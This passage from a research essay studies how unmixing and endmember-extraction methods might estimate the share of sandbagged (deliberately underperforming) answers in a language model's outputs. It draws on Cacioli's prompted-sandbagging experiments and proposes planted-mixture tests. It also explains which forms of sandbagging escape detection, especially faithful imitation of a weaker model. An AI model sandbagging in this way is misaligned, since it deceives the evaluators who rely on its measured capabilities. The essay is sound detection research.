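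Counting noise also differs from Gaussian noise of a fixed size. It is zero in a context that always produces the same answer type, and larger in one that produces an even mix. For a rare answer type the noise is skewed, because a frequency can't fall below zero. With hundreds of samples, a Gaussian approximates the noise well for common answer types, but the size of the noise still varies between contexts.

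### Modes with a small share

A mode with a 1% share is absent from 100 samples about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. An evaluator would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, a single response reveals the mode only if no other mode would have produced it. In the first table, a 1% share of sandbagging raises the error rate from 10% to 10.4%. The evaluator would need more than 20,000 samples for this difference to reach two standard errors, even if they knew the honest error rate exactly.

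Estimating the mode's own profile is even harder. If the context with the most sandbagging contains only 1%, the evaluator has to extrapolate from it to a point 100 times as far from the honest endmember, which multiplies the noise by 100. With 10,000 samples, the frequency of wrong answers has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so an estimated error rate of about 50% for the sandbagging mode would have a standard error of 30 points.

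A mode that is rare overall is much easier to find if it dominates a few contexts. Suppose sandbagging accounts for 1% of all samples because it produces every answer in one context out of 100. SPA could find the mode from 100 samples in that one context. But pp-SPA would probably miss it, because in practice the method deletes any profile with fewer than three profiles nearby, counting itself. This rule can't distinguish a rare mode from a formatting fault, so the evaluator should read the transcripts from every context whose profile is deleted.

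### What it takes to study a behaviour at 1 in 100,000

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts to study behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. A behaviour that rare should appear about 500 times in 50 million responses, enough to bring the standard error below 5% of the estimated frequency.

The researchers could collect so many samples because they used a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and stopped each response at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also chose behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or the use of a Chinese character. Detecting sandbagging would require a judge. If the behaviour occurred about once in 100,000 responses and the judge wrongly flagged one response in 1,000, it would produce about 100 false examples for every true one.

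The benchmark is meant to find a way to produce such examples with less compute. Each method has to build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses. Xun and colleagues then measure how closely those responses match the ones in which the original model shows the behaviour unprompted. Adding a system prompt or altering the model's internal activity took little compute, but the resulting examples differed a lot from the real ones and improved little after about 100,000 model runs. Training the model further on real examples caught up after about a million runs and kept improving, but those examples have to come from the large-scale sampling that the methods are meant to avoid.

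For unmixing, these results support the earlier worry that a prompt which makes a mode common may also change its profile.

### More contexts or more samples per context?

Suppose an evaluator can afford 10,000 responses. The table shows how misleading the worst context would typically be if the model were entirely honest and had an error rate of 10% in every context:

| Contexts | Samples in each | Wrong answers in the worst context | Apparent sandbagging share |
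| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11.4% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 18% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 100% |

With 1,000 contexts, there is an 80% chance that the model gets five or more of ten answers wrong in at least one of them. SPA would probably select such a context and return something close to the sandbagging endmember, even though the model never sandbags. With ten contexts the noise is small, but the evaluator may not have a pure context for every mode, or contexts varied enough to recover the modes without pure ones.

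We can use the bound that Saberi and colleagues proved to look for a compromise. The square of the SNR is proportional to $r$, the number of samples per context, so the exponent is $c/r$ for some constant $c$. The total number of responses is the number of contexts times $r$, which is proportional to

$$r\,e^{c/r}.$$

The total number of responses needed is smallest when $r=c$. If $c$ were 100, drawing only 25 samples per context would require five times as many responses as this minimum, while drawing 400 would require about twice as many. Since the evaluator doesn't know $c$, drawing too many samples per context is safer than drawing too few.

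The contexts also don't all need the same number of samples. Since noise matters most at the extremes, the evaluator can take a moderate number of samples in many contexts, then resample the most extreme contexts much more heavily. The new samples should replace the old ones, because the evaluator used the old ones to select those contexts. In the honest model, the error rate of a context with 18 wrong answers out of 100 would fall back to about 10%, while a context with real sandbagging would keep its high error rate.

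Resampling doesn't help with a mode that has a 1% share in every context. The 10,000 responses would include about 100 from that mode, but unmixing can't separate it from the others because its share never varies. The evaluator would first have to find a context in which the mode is more common.

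## When do modes fail to separate linearly?

Unmixing can fail even with unlimited samples and plenty of contexts, because of where the modes lie or how they combine. "Linear" refers to two separate conditions here. Modes are linearly separable if a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold, can tell them apart. Mixing is linear if a context's profile is the average of the endmembers, weighted by their shares.

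Either condition can hold without the other. No classifier can tell honest wrong answers from deliberate ones when the wording is identical, yet the frequency of wrong answers still mixes linearly. A linear classifier may perfectly separate pure refusals from compliant replies, even if a reply that blends the two has an embedding far from the line joining theirs.

To find every corner, unmixing needs a linear rule that separates each mode's endmember from all the others, but it doesn't need to classify single answers. Such a rule exists exactly when the endmember lies outside the convex hull of the others.

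### A mode hidden between the others

Suppose a model takes four-option multiple-choice tests in one of three modes: it answers correctly, it guesses, or it switches at random between the two on each question. Its accuracies are 100%, 25% and 62.5% respectively. These modes mix linearly, but the switching mode's accuracy is halfway between the other two, so no single accuracy threshold separates it from both. An unmixing algorithm would return only the other two modes, and would describe a context containing only the switching mode as half correct answering and half guessing.

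That description is accurate for the individual answers, but it omits the single policy that produced them. This omission matters if the policy is a deliberate way to lower the score.

Grouped samples can reveal the policy. If both answers in a pair come from the same hidden mode, the switching mode gets both right 39% of the time, while an even mixture of the outer modes does so 53% of the time. Groups of five are enough to identify all three modes from right and wrong answers alone, by the theorem of Vandermeulen and Scott. The evaluator could also record another feature, such as whether the chain of thought mentions a target score. If only the switching mode has this feature, its endmember moves off the line between the other two.

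Another remedy assumes that each context contains only a few modes. Suppose three modes give mostly correct, mostly vague and mostly wrong answers, respectively, and a fourth gives all three types about equally often. The fourth endmember then lies inside the triangle formed by the others. If no context contains more than two modes, contexts can lie only on the sides of the triangle or on the three lines from the inner endmember to the corners, and those inner lines reveal the fourth mode.

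Nadisic, Vandaele and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called BRASSENS in *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020). It first finds the outer corners with a relative of SPA. It then repeatedly picks the profile that mixtures of two selected profiles fit worst, until every profile fits. Finally, it discards any inner candidate that is itself a mixture of two other selected profiles. Nadisic and colleagues proved that, without noise, this recovers every mode that has a pure context, as long as no mode's endmember is a mixture of two observed profiles. The switching mode breaks that condition because it lies exactly between correct answering and guessing, so the algorithm would discard it.

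### More modes than the measurements can hold

With only two measurements, such as accuracy and refusal rate, every profile is a point in a plane, so four modes cannot form a simplex. Here are four invented ones, whose remaining answers are vague or wrong:

| Mode | Accuracy | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Sandbagging | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Persona-shifted | 0.50 | 0.40 |
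| Evasive | 0.10 | 0.40 |

These endmembers form a parallelogram, so a linear rule can separate each from the other three, and the mixing is also linear. But a context with 45% accuracy and 25% refusals could be half honest and half evasive, half sandbagging and half persona-shifted, or an equal mixture of all four modes. Alcacer and colleagues note that the archetypes an algorithm uses for such a point often depend on the optimiser.

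An evaluator who counted dimensions would conclude that there are three modes. That would be worse, because any triangle containing all four endmembers has at least two corners that match none of them. If the persona-shifted mode had 45% accuracy and a 20% refusal rate, it would lie inside the triangle formed by the other three and get no endmember.

Limiting each context to two modes also helps here. Without noise, the only mixture in the table that remains ambiguous is the one at 45% and 25%, where the diagonals cross. Nadisic and colleagues tried this approach on a satellite image, keeping only 3 of its 162 wavelength bands and assuming at most two materials per pixel. BRASSENS found five endmembers, including an interior one. An algorithm without the two-material limit also found five, but it mixed rooftops into both the vegetation and road endmembers. BRASSENS kept vegetation and road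 apart, although one of its endmembers still combined rooftops with road.

The assumption is reasonable for a sharp image, where a pixel covers little ground. It is harder to justify for a language model that might answer honestly, evade and sandbag on the same prompt. Adding a measurement is usually safer. For example, the evaluator could measure accuracy separately on easy and hard questions. This requires no new samples, but each mode must have the same share on both kinds of question.

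### A mode that changes with the subject

A model may evade medical questions by recommending a doctor, and political ones by listing opposing views. Suppose the honest mode looks the same on both subjects but the evasive mode does not:

| Mode | Clear position | Recommends a professional | Lists opposing views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Evasive on medicine | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
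| Evasive on politics | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The political contexts lie on one straight line and the medical contexts on another, and the two lines point in different directions. If the evaluator pools the subjects, an algorithm will find three corners, which suggests two kinds of evasion. If the evaluator estimates the endmembers from political questions and applies them to medical ones, a completely evasive medical context will appear only 45% evasive.

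In remote sensing, the same problem is called spectral variability. *Spectral Variability in Hyperspectral Data Unmixing* (Borsoi, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2020) describes both errors: wrong abundances and too many endmembers.

A common remedy is a library that holds several versions of each material's spectrum. For every pixel, an algorithm called MESMA tries each combination of one version per material and keeps the one that fits best. With ten versions of each of four modes, that would be 10,000 fits per context. The library is a bigger obstacle than computing time, because the evaluator would need a known pure example of each mode on each subject. Someone with those examples has already done much of the work that blind unmixing is meant to do. A large library also makes the answer less certain, because different combinations can fit almost equally well.

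Local unmixing divides an image into small regions, where the spectra hardly vary, and unmixes each region separately, without a library. For a language model, the regions would be subjects. Each subject would need contexts varied enough to determine its own modes. If there are two modes, that means a pure context for each mode.

The evaluator then has to match the modes across subjects, and matching them by similarity can give the wrong result. In the table, evasion on medicine is closer to the honest mode (distance 0.82) than to evasion on politics (0.88), so a clustering algorithm could group medical evasion with honesty. Allowing only one mode from each subject per group would prevent this error in the example, because the honest endmembers are identical.

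Analysts can also discard the wavelength bands in which a material varies most. The equivalent for a language model is to merge the two styles of evasion and record only whether the model takes a clear position. With endmembers from political questions, this raises the estimated evasion in the completely evasive medical context from 45% to 75%. The remaining error arises because the model takes a clear position more often when it evades medical questions than when it evades political ones.

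Much of the variation in satellite images comes from lighting, which roughly multiplies a whole spectrum by a constant. *Spectral Variability Aware Blind Hyperspectral Image Unmixing Based on Convex Geometry* (Drumetz, Chanussot and colleagues, 2019) shows that the data then fill a cone instead of a simplex, and that suitably rescaling each pixel turns the cone back into a simplex. Counts of phrases per reply can vary in the same way, unlike answer frequencies, which always add up to one. For example, a prompt that doubles the length of the replies may also double the number of apologies, caveats and disclaimers. Rescaling the counts would remove the effect of length, but it would also magnify the noise in contexts whose replies contain almost none of these phrases, as it does in very dark pixels.

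The most flexible methods give every pixel its own version of each endmember. Brezini, Deville and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing using a Structured Linear Mixing Model with Additive Spectral Variability*, start from one reference spectrum per material and let each pixel's version move up or down in every band, with a penalty for large movements. With four modes and ten answer letters, this method would fit 40 endmember values per context to explain ten frequencies, so the penalty and the starting point would largely determine the result. Brezini and colleagues take their starting point from a library extracted from the image, so the method would still need good examples of each mode.

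### Modes that blend within a response

In the cases so far, each sample comes from one mode. Suppose instead that two modes influence every answer at once. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. If each mode contributes half of the score, their probabilities multiply, and the result is the normalised geometric mean of the two. Here is the calculation for a one-word answer of three possible types:

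| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First mode | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Second mode | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| Square root of the product | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.100 |
| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |

The blend of these two modes gives type 3 answers 15% of the time, but each mode alone gives them only 10% of the time. Any average of the two modes would also give them 10% of the time, so the blend can't be an average. This problem doesn't come from poor separability, since a linear classifier could easily tell the modes apart.

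If the balance between the modes varies from context to context, the profiles trace a curve that bulges towards type 3. An evaluator would count two dimensions and infer three modes. N-FINDR would return the two real modes and the context nearest the middle of the curve, which would be misread as a pure third mode. If the evaluator fitted only two endmembers, the estimated shares would be correct at the midpoint, but a 75:25 blend would be estimated as 80:20.

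The pattern of contexts can help distinguish a real third mode from blending. If a third mode's share varied independently, the contexts would spread over a triangle, whereas blending leaves them on a curve.

Taking logarithms straightens the curve. In logarithms of the ratios to type 3, the two modes are at (2.08, 0) and (0, 2.08), and the blend is halfway between them at (1.04, 1.04). Remote sensing has a close parallel in sand and other fine-grained mixtures, where light bounces between the grains. *A laboratory-created dataset with ground-truth for hyperspectral unmixing evaluation* (2019) explains that such a mixture is linear in the grains' albedo, the fraction of light they scatter, and becomes nonlinear when converted to reflectance. Borsoi and colleagues caution that undoing the conversion requires details of the scene that analysts rarely have.

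The evaluator likewise has to know which kind of mixing took place. If half the samples came from each mode, the true average would have logarithms of (1.50, 1.50), which is off the line in the opposite direction. The log transformation would then create a spurious third mode instead of removing one. It also fails when an answer type has zero frequency, and it exaggerates the noise in rare types.

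Another approach adds terms for the interactions between modes. Dobigeon, Tourneret and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images*, review models of this kind for light that reflects off two materials, such as soil and leaves. One model treats each pair's interaction as an additional, virtual endmember, so four materials give ten endmembers. In others, the interaction is proportional to the product of the two abundances, so it disappears when either material is absent. When they simulated these product-based models, the pure spectra remained the extreme points, so ordinary algorithms may still find them when the interactions are weak.

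The earlier explanation of partial compliance, in which the model decides separately in each half of a response whether to refuse, has the same form. If the chance of refusing is $q$ in each half, the frequencies of refuse, partial and comply are

$$q^2,\quad 2q(1-q),\quad (1-q)^2.$$

As $q$ varies between contexts, these profiles trace a curve from pure compliance to pure refusal. If the contexts cover the whole curve, N-FINDR would return both ends and the profile (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), which an evaluator could easily mistake for a mode of partial compliance.

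### Why temperature matters

Changing the sampling temperature has a similar effect. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the scores by $T$ before exponentiating them, which raises each next-word probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a one-word answer, the first mode in the last table would change from (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) at a temperature of 1 to about (0.59, 0.21, 0.21) at 2 and about (0.97, 0.015, 0.015) at 0.5.

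As the temperature rises, the answers within each mode become closer to equally frequent. An evaluator who pools contexts from different temperatures could therefore infer an extra mode that answers almost at random. Temperature also changes each mode's share of the outputs. For example, if the first word determines the mode and the modes split 60:40 at a temperature of 1, they split 69:31 at 0.5. The effect on the frequencies of longer answers is harder to predict because those answers involve many random draws. Using the same temperature in every context avoids these problems.

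### Modes that lie on a curve

Some behaviours vary by degree. Suppose a model can aim for any score and gives up on hard questions first, as if imitating a weaker model. As its target falls, its accuracy on hard questions drops from 60% to 20% while its accuracy on easy questions stays at 90%. Then its accuracy on easy questions drops to 30%. Unmixing would return three modes: the start, the point where accuracy on easy questions begins to fall, and the end. It would describe a context with 60% accuracy on easy questions and 20% on hard ones as an even mixture of the last two modes, although the model is following one policy with an intermediate target.

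Kernel archetypal analysis is designed for curved data. Ordinary archetypal analysis needs only the inner products between profiles, so the analyst can replace them with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. This has the same effect as transforming the profiles nonlinearly and running the usual algorithm on the result. But an archetype in the transformed space generally doesn't correspond to any profile in the original space, so the evaluator can't describe it as a set of answer frequencies. Alcacer and colleagues note that requiring each archetype to be an observed profile avoids this problem.

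Neural versions learn the transformation from the data. AAnet trains one network to transform the profiles so that weighted averages of a few archetypes fit them well, and another to reverse the transformation. DeepAA fixes the archetypes at the corners of a simplex before training the networks. Either method might straighten the bent path of falling accuracies into a segment between full effort and the lowest target. A position on that segment would show how low the target accuracy was, not the share of samples in which the model sandbagged.

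The extra flexibility allows more solutions to fit the data equally well. With two modes, the first network could replace every share $a$ with $a^2$ and the second could undo the change. The reconstruction would be just as good, but a 50% share would become 25%. Alcacer and colleagues warn that a flexible enough network can move almost any observations to the corners. Ordinary archetypal analysis at least requires archetypes to lie within the convex hull of the data. AAnet adds noise during training to discourage bad solutions, but this doesn't rule them out. DeepAA can use extra information about each observation, and in one study, changing that information produced substantially different archetypes from the same molecules. An evaluator who supplied labels such as "told to underperform" might get modes that mostly reflect the labels.

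A slightly better fit is also weak evidence that the data are curved. Dobigeon and colleagues compared two-dimensional linear and nonlinear representations of a forest image. The nonlinear one reduced the average error from 0.0084 to 0.0079, about 6%, which they took as evidence of nonlinear mixing. But a more flexible model can often reduce the error that much by fitting noise, so an evaluator should compare the two models' errors on new samples.

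Uniqueness is possible if the distortion is simple enough. Lyu and Fu (2021), in *Identifiability-Guaranteed Simplex-Structured Post-Nonlinear Mixture Learning via Autoencoder*, assume that the modes first mix linearly and that an unknown function then distorts each measurement separately:

$$x_j = g_j\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k m_{jk}\Big), \qquad j = 1,\dots,d.$$

This could happen if a judge read all of a context's responses together and rated their caution, warmth and so on from 0 to 10, with ratings that level off near the top of the scale. The method looks for an invertible correction to each measurement such that the corrected values add up to one in every context. Lyu and Fu proved that, for almost all sets of endmembers and with smooth functions, the corrections remove the distortion if

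$$3 \le K \le d \le \frac{K(K-1)}{2}.$$

The upper limit on the number of measurements comes from counting equations. Differentiating the sum twice with respect to the shares gives $K(K-1)/2$ equations for the remaining curvature of the $d$ corrected measurements. If there are at least as many equations as unknowns, the only solution is almost always zero curvature, and ordinary unmixing can then be applied. With four modes, the evaluator needs between four and six measurements. With more than six, some solutions leave the data curved, but the evaluator can avoid this by requiring smaller groups of measurements to each add up to one.

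This method can't correct a full set of answer frequencies, because they already add up to one and leaving them unchanged satisfies the criterion. But it could work on the ratio of each frequency to that of one reference answer type. When modes blend multiplicatively, each ratio is the exponential of a linear mixture, so the method could in principle learn the logarithm instead of assuming it. For four modes, that would require five to seven answer types. It would also take a lot of data. The proven bound on the average squared curvature shrinks with the fourth root of the number of contexts, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many contexts.

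## Can honest and sandbagged answers be separated?

The honest and sandbagging profiles in the earlier examples are invented, but an experiment by Cacioli provides real ones for a small model. Cacioli had already found that Llama-3-8B favoured the middle letters when told to underperform on ten-option questions. But the options always appeared in the same order, so tempting wrong answers might have been more common at those letters.

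To rule this out, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) rotated the answer options. Three small models answered the same 2,000 questions on physics, law, psychology and economics under honest and sandbagging instructions. They answered each question with the options in their original order, and again with every option moved by the same number of places.

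| Model | Accuracy: honest | Accuracy: sandbagging | Entropy: honest | Entropy: sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.0% | 21.7% | 0.972 | 0.681 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.1% | 43.8% | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.0% | 40.5% | 0.988 | 0.983 |

Entropy here measures how evenly a model's answers are spread over the ten letters, from 0 if it always picks the same letter to 1 if it picks all ten equally often. Only Llama-3-8B changed much. Under the sandbagging instruction, it chose E for 51.2% of the questions, F for 17.2% and G for 12.1%. After the rotation, which made every letter stand for a different option, the figures were 49.9%, 17.5% and 12.8%. The preference therefore comes from the model, not the questions, but the experiment can't distinguish a preference for the letter E from one for the fifth position.

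The result for individual questions was less clear. Cacioli had decided in advance to count the preference as confirmed only if the model kept the same letter after rotation on more than half of the questions. The model kept the same letter on 37.3%, followed the text of its first choice to a new letter on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%, so the preregistered result was ambiguous. A repeat with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 was also inconclusive, though E and F remained the most common letters.

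Cacioli concluded that the threshold was a poor choice, and a simple calculation supports this. If the model had ignored the questions and picked letters at random with the frequencies above, its two letters would have matched only about 31% of the time. But it would have followed the text on only about 8% of questions, so the content of the options still influenced some answers.

The content and the letter seem to act together within a single answer. Picking letters blindly gives 10% accuracy if correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. If the model had reached 21.7% by answering 42% of the questions honestly and the rest blindly, it would have got at least 16% right when the correct answer was A. After the rotation, it got only 4.3% right when the correct answer was A and 72.1% when it was E. This looks more like the multiplicative blend of two modes than a switch between them.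 An evaluator can still treat the result as one sandbagging mode if its profile stays the same across contexts.

### Unmixing the letters

The following calculation, which is not Cacioli's, illustrates how unmixing could use these frequencies. Suppose the honest mode uses all ten letters equally, and the sandbagging mode spreads its remaining 19.5% evenly over the other seven letters. The entropy of this simplified sandbagging profile is 0.69, close to the measured 0.68.

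| Profile | E | F | G | Each other letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Sandbagging | 51.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| 40% sandbagging, 60% honest | 26.5% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 7.1% |

An evaluator who knows both endmembers can recover the share in the last row from the letter E alone:

$$\frac{0.265-0.100}{0.512-0.100} = 0.40.$$

With 200 answers, this estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.08. Using all ten letters reduces it to between 0.06 and 0.07, depending on how the evaluator weights them. Estimating the share from accuracy, which falls from 38.0% to 21.7% between the two modes, would give a standard error of 0.20.

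Unmixing also has an advantage over looking for low entropy, which Cacioli proposes as a sign of this kind of sandbagging. Entropy does not mix linearly. The batch with 40% sandbagging has an entropy of 0.94, above the cut-off of 0.90 that Cacioli used to identify the collapse. In this example, the sandbagged share would have to reach about 55% before the entropy fell below it.

### Without the endmembers

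Now suppose the evaluator has never seen either pure mode and has only two batches of answers, one 20% sandbagged and the other 60%. A method that assumes pure contexts, such as the successive projection algorithm, returns those two batches as the modes.

Non-negativity alone leaves a wide range of alternatives. On a scale where 0 is the honest profile and 1 is the sandbagging profile, one endmember can lie anywhere from −0.24 to 0.2 and the other anywhere from 0.6 to 1.39. The limits are the points where some letter's frequency reaches zero. At −0.24 the mode never answers E, and at 1.39 it answers only E, F or G. These choices lead to very different estimates for a third batch whose true share is 40%:

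| Position of the two assumed modes | Estimated sandbagging share |
| --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 (the true modes) | 40% |
| 0.2 and 0.6 (the two batches) | 50% |
| 0.2 and 1.39 | 17% |
| −0.24 and 0.6 | 76% |
| −0.24 and 1.39 | 39% |

The last row is close to the truth only by luck. With the same two modes, an entirely honest batch would appear 15% sandbagged.

An evaluator who can obtain a batch that is certainly honest can fix that end of the line at 0. The estimate for the third batch then lies between 29% and 67%, depending on where the sandbagging mode is. To narrow this range, the evaluator needs a purer example of sandbagging or another reason to prefer one endmember.

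Psychologists who study feigned illness have a similar problem, because they usually can't establish who is feigning. Some have tried to estimate the accuracy of their tests from groups that contain both feigners and genuine patients. *A Bayesian Approach to Mixed Group Validation of Performance Validity Tests* (Mossman, Miller and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations showing that typical versions of this approach can give vague, biased or logically impossible results, and proposes a Bayesian version to avoid these problems.

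### Different instructions, different corners

The sandbagging profile isn't stable enough for the evaluator to borrow its endmember from an earlier experiment. In Cacioli's first test on the same questions, Llama-3-8B chose E only 31.8% of the time under a sandbagging instruction, compared with 51.2% in the rotation study. Sampling noise can't account for the difference, because the model always gave its most likely answer. If the evaluator used 51.2% when the true figure was 31.8%, and looked only at the letter E, they would estimate a 40% share of sandbagged answers as 21%. The opposite mistake would produce an estimate of 76%.

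The preferred letter can change as well. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave the same questions to Llama-3-8B and its successor with six different instructions to answer badly. These are the most common letters under three of them:

| Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underperform deliberately | E, 49.6% | G, 64.3% |
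| Imitate a less capable model | E, 53.3% | G, 72.1% |
| Work out the right answer, then avoid it | I, 99.9% | I, 87.4% |

An evaluator who pooled these contexts could find several corners and conclude that the models sandbag in several ways. The corner at I would be particularly misleading, because both models also chose I every time when Cacioli gave them only the answer format and no question. The instruction to avoid the right answer may have been too complicated for them, so the same corner could result from a failed attempt at sandbagging or from a prompt with the question missing.

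A vague instruction to answer badly, by contrast, lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points but left the answer letters fairly evenly distributed, with an entropy of 0.92 in both models. A letter profile would therefore show little of this underperformance.

A method that looks only at the answer letters could also miss a model that recognises the right answers and avoids them. In the first experiment, Cacioli told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen-2.5-7B, which had largely ignored the instruction to underperform, then got only 2.4% of the economics questions right, far below the 10% expected from guessing. If the correct answers are evenly distributed, a model can avoid them and still use every letter about equally often. Recording accuracy along with the letters would reveal this behaviour. A more capable model may well choose wrong answers by their content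 instead of their position, so the preference for E is not a general sign of sandbagging.

Even with the plain sandbagging instruction, letter frequencies miss some of the models' behaviour. Both Llama models chose one letter much more often than the others, but they were still more likely to be right on easier questions. An evaluator could count each letter separately for easy and hard questions, or count correct answers separately for each position of the right answer. These joint frequencies also mix linearly, and they could separate modes that use the letters in similar proportions.

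### Imitating a weaker model

The hard case is a model that underperforms exactly as a weaker, honest model would. On every question, it gives each possible answer with the same probability as the weaker model. Sandbagging and honest weakness then share a single endmember $m$, and for any shares $a_s$ and $a_w$,

$$a_s m + a_w m = (a_s + a_w)\,m.$$

The profile determines the sum of the two shares but not how that sum divides between them. Taking more samples doesn't help, and neither does measuring another feature of the answers, because its average is also the same in both cases. Analysing answers in groups doesn't help either if the imitation extends to how answers vary together.

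Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right when it tries, and a weaker model gets 50%. If the stronger model sometimes imitates the weaker one, unmixing may find corners at 80% and 50% and estimate their shares correctly. But the lower corner could also come from honest failure, perhaps because some prompts are badly formatted or in a language the model handles less well. If the model underperforms in every context, the evaluator sees only the 50% corner and has no sign that the model can do better.

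If the sandbagging mode imitates a weaker honest mode imperfectly, the remaining difference may still be too small to use. Suppose the only useful difference is that the sandbagging mode chooses E 12% of the time and the weaker honest mode 10%. The evaluator would need about 42,000 answers to estimate a 40% share as precisely as in the example with 200 answers.

People who fake poor performance often do it badly enough to leave a larger difference. *Simulation of dyslexia* compared students who pretended to have dyslexia with students who had it and with typical readers. Both groups of honest students read real words better than made-up ones, while the pretenders read made-up words better. Four reading and naming tasks identified 85.7% of the pretenders and flagged no honest student, although the sample of students with dyslexia was small. This suggests measuring several skills, since an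 imitator may match the overall score but not the pattern across skills.

The Llama models also imitated a less capable model poorly, since the instruction to do so strengthened their letter preference. Van der Weij and colleagues' *AI Sandbagging* reported "mediocre success" in making a model mimic a weaker model's answers. However, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that black-box detection, which relies on outputs alone, failed when models imitated a weaker model well.

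An evaluator therefore needs evidence of what the model can do. *Propensities Please* compares a model's answers when the prompt contains only the task with its answers when the prompt also contains a note saying that answering more questions correctly will lead to the removal of a capability. If the model does well without the note and badly with it, it is capable of doing well. The note might also distract an honest model, so a sensible check would be to add a similar note with no consequences attached. The comparison can't detect a model that underperforms both with and without the note.

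### A planted-mixture test

An evaluator has to measure how well unmixing works on a real model's sandbagging, because no theorem can establish it. The evaluator can collect one pool of honest answers and one of sandbagged answers to the same questions, combine them in known proportions, and check whether the method recovers those proportions. A first version could use the 29,600 individual responses Cacioli has published, without running a model.

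Researchers who estimate proportions in other fields already test their methods on samples where the true share is known. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, tested methods for problems such as estimating what fraction of virus samples resist a treatment. For most of their datasets, they drew ten test sets at each true share from 0% to 100%, in steps of one percentage point. They measured each method's average error, the width of its uncertainty intervals, and how often those intervals contained the true share.

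Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied the idea to text by estimating how much of the peer reviewing at AI conferences came from language models. They treated the reviews as a mixture of human and AI writing, each with its own adjective frequencies. To test the method, they added AI text to older reviews at shares from 0% to 25%. The error in the estimated share stayed below 1.8 percentage points on later reviews from the conference that supplied the training data, and below 2.4 points at two other conferences. This shows that the approach can work on text when examples of both endmembers are available, though human and AI reviews may be easier to tell apart than two modes of one model.

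The evaluator could build batches of 200 questions, varying the share of sandbagged answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Within each batch, the evaluator should choose at random which questions get a sandbagged answer. Otherwise the sandbagged answers might go mostly to hard questions, and the method could appear to detect sandbagging when it was detecting difficulty.

The evaluator should run the test once with the endmembers supplied and once without. Some trials without them should use only shares between 20% and 60%, where theory predicts that a two-mode method will fail. The test must also include batches with no sandbagging, because a method may give a small positive estimate even when the true share is zero. Liang and colleagues, for example, estimated an AI share of 1.6% for reviews at one conference held before ChatGPT existed.

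A model told to sandbag does not always do so. In *A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* (Ortega, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2012), two of the 12 students told to feign a memory problem ignored the instruction and got 44 of 45 questions right. Similarly, a batch with 40% of its answers from Qwen-2.5-7B's sandbagging condition would contain hardly any sandbagging. The evaluator should plant answers only from conditions in which the model's behaviour clearly changed, and should keep or drop each condition as a whole, because keeping only the answers that look sandbagged would make the test too easy.

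Tests with planted shares cover only part of the problem, because both pools keep the same profile in every batch. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that this kind of test has dominated research on estimating proportions, and that its authors know of no standard test for other kinds of change. The evaluator should therefore hold out whole contexts. For example, the method could learn its endmembers from physics and economics questions with one sandbagging instruction, then be tested on law questions with another. A further trial could use a newer version of the model. The change from E to G between the two Llama models suggests that this would be a hard test.

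Planted batches also mix linearly because the evaluator makes them by combining finished answers. If a model under less explicit pressure blends honesty and sandbagging within each answer, the method may do worse than it does on planted batches.

The most important control is an honest but weaker model. Ortega and colleagues show why its ability has to be close to that of the sandbagging model. Their second experiment compared 12 stroke patients with 12 students coached to feign memory problems. Their method estimated that 50.4% of the participants were feigning, with a 95% interval from 33% to 67%, and classified everyone correctly. But the patients got at least 41 of 45 questions right and the students at most 37, so the groups were easy to separate. The 50.4% estimate is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the prior was centred on 50%.

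For Llama-3-8B, the control should get about 21.7% of the questions right, like the sandbagging mode, and ideally it should fail on similar questions. The evaluator would then replace the sandbagged answers in some batches with the control's honest ones. A method that relied on accuracy would report the same amount of sandbagging in both sets of batches. A method that relied on letters would do better if the control spread its answers evenly. But if the control chose E 20% of the time out of ordinary habit, a batch of only its answers would appear 24% sandbagged. The evaluator should use several weaker models, since each may have its own habits, and count any sandbagging the method reports in their answers as a false alarm.

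## What have related methods recovered from language models so far?

Nobody appears to have published a test of unmixing on a planted mixture of honest and sandbagged answers. A limited search found no study that uses endmember extraction or archetypal analysis to separate behavioural modes in a language model's sampled outputs. The existing evidence comes from related problems, and mostly from methods that need access to the model's parameters or internal activity.

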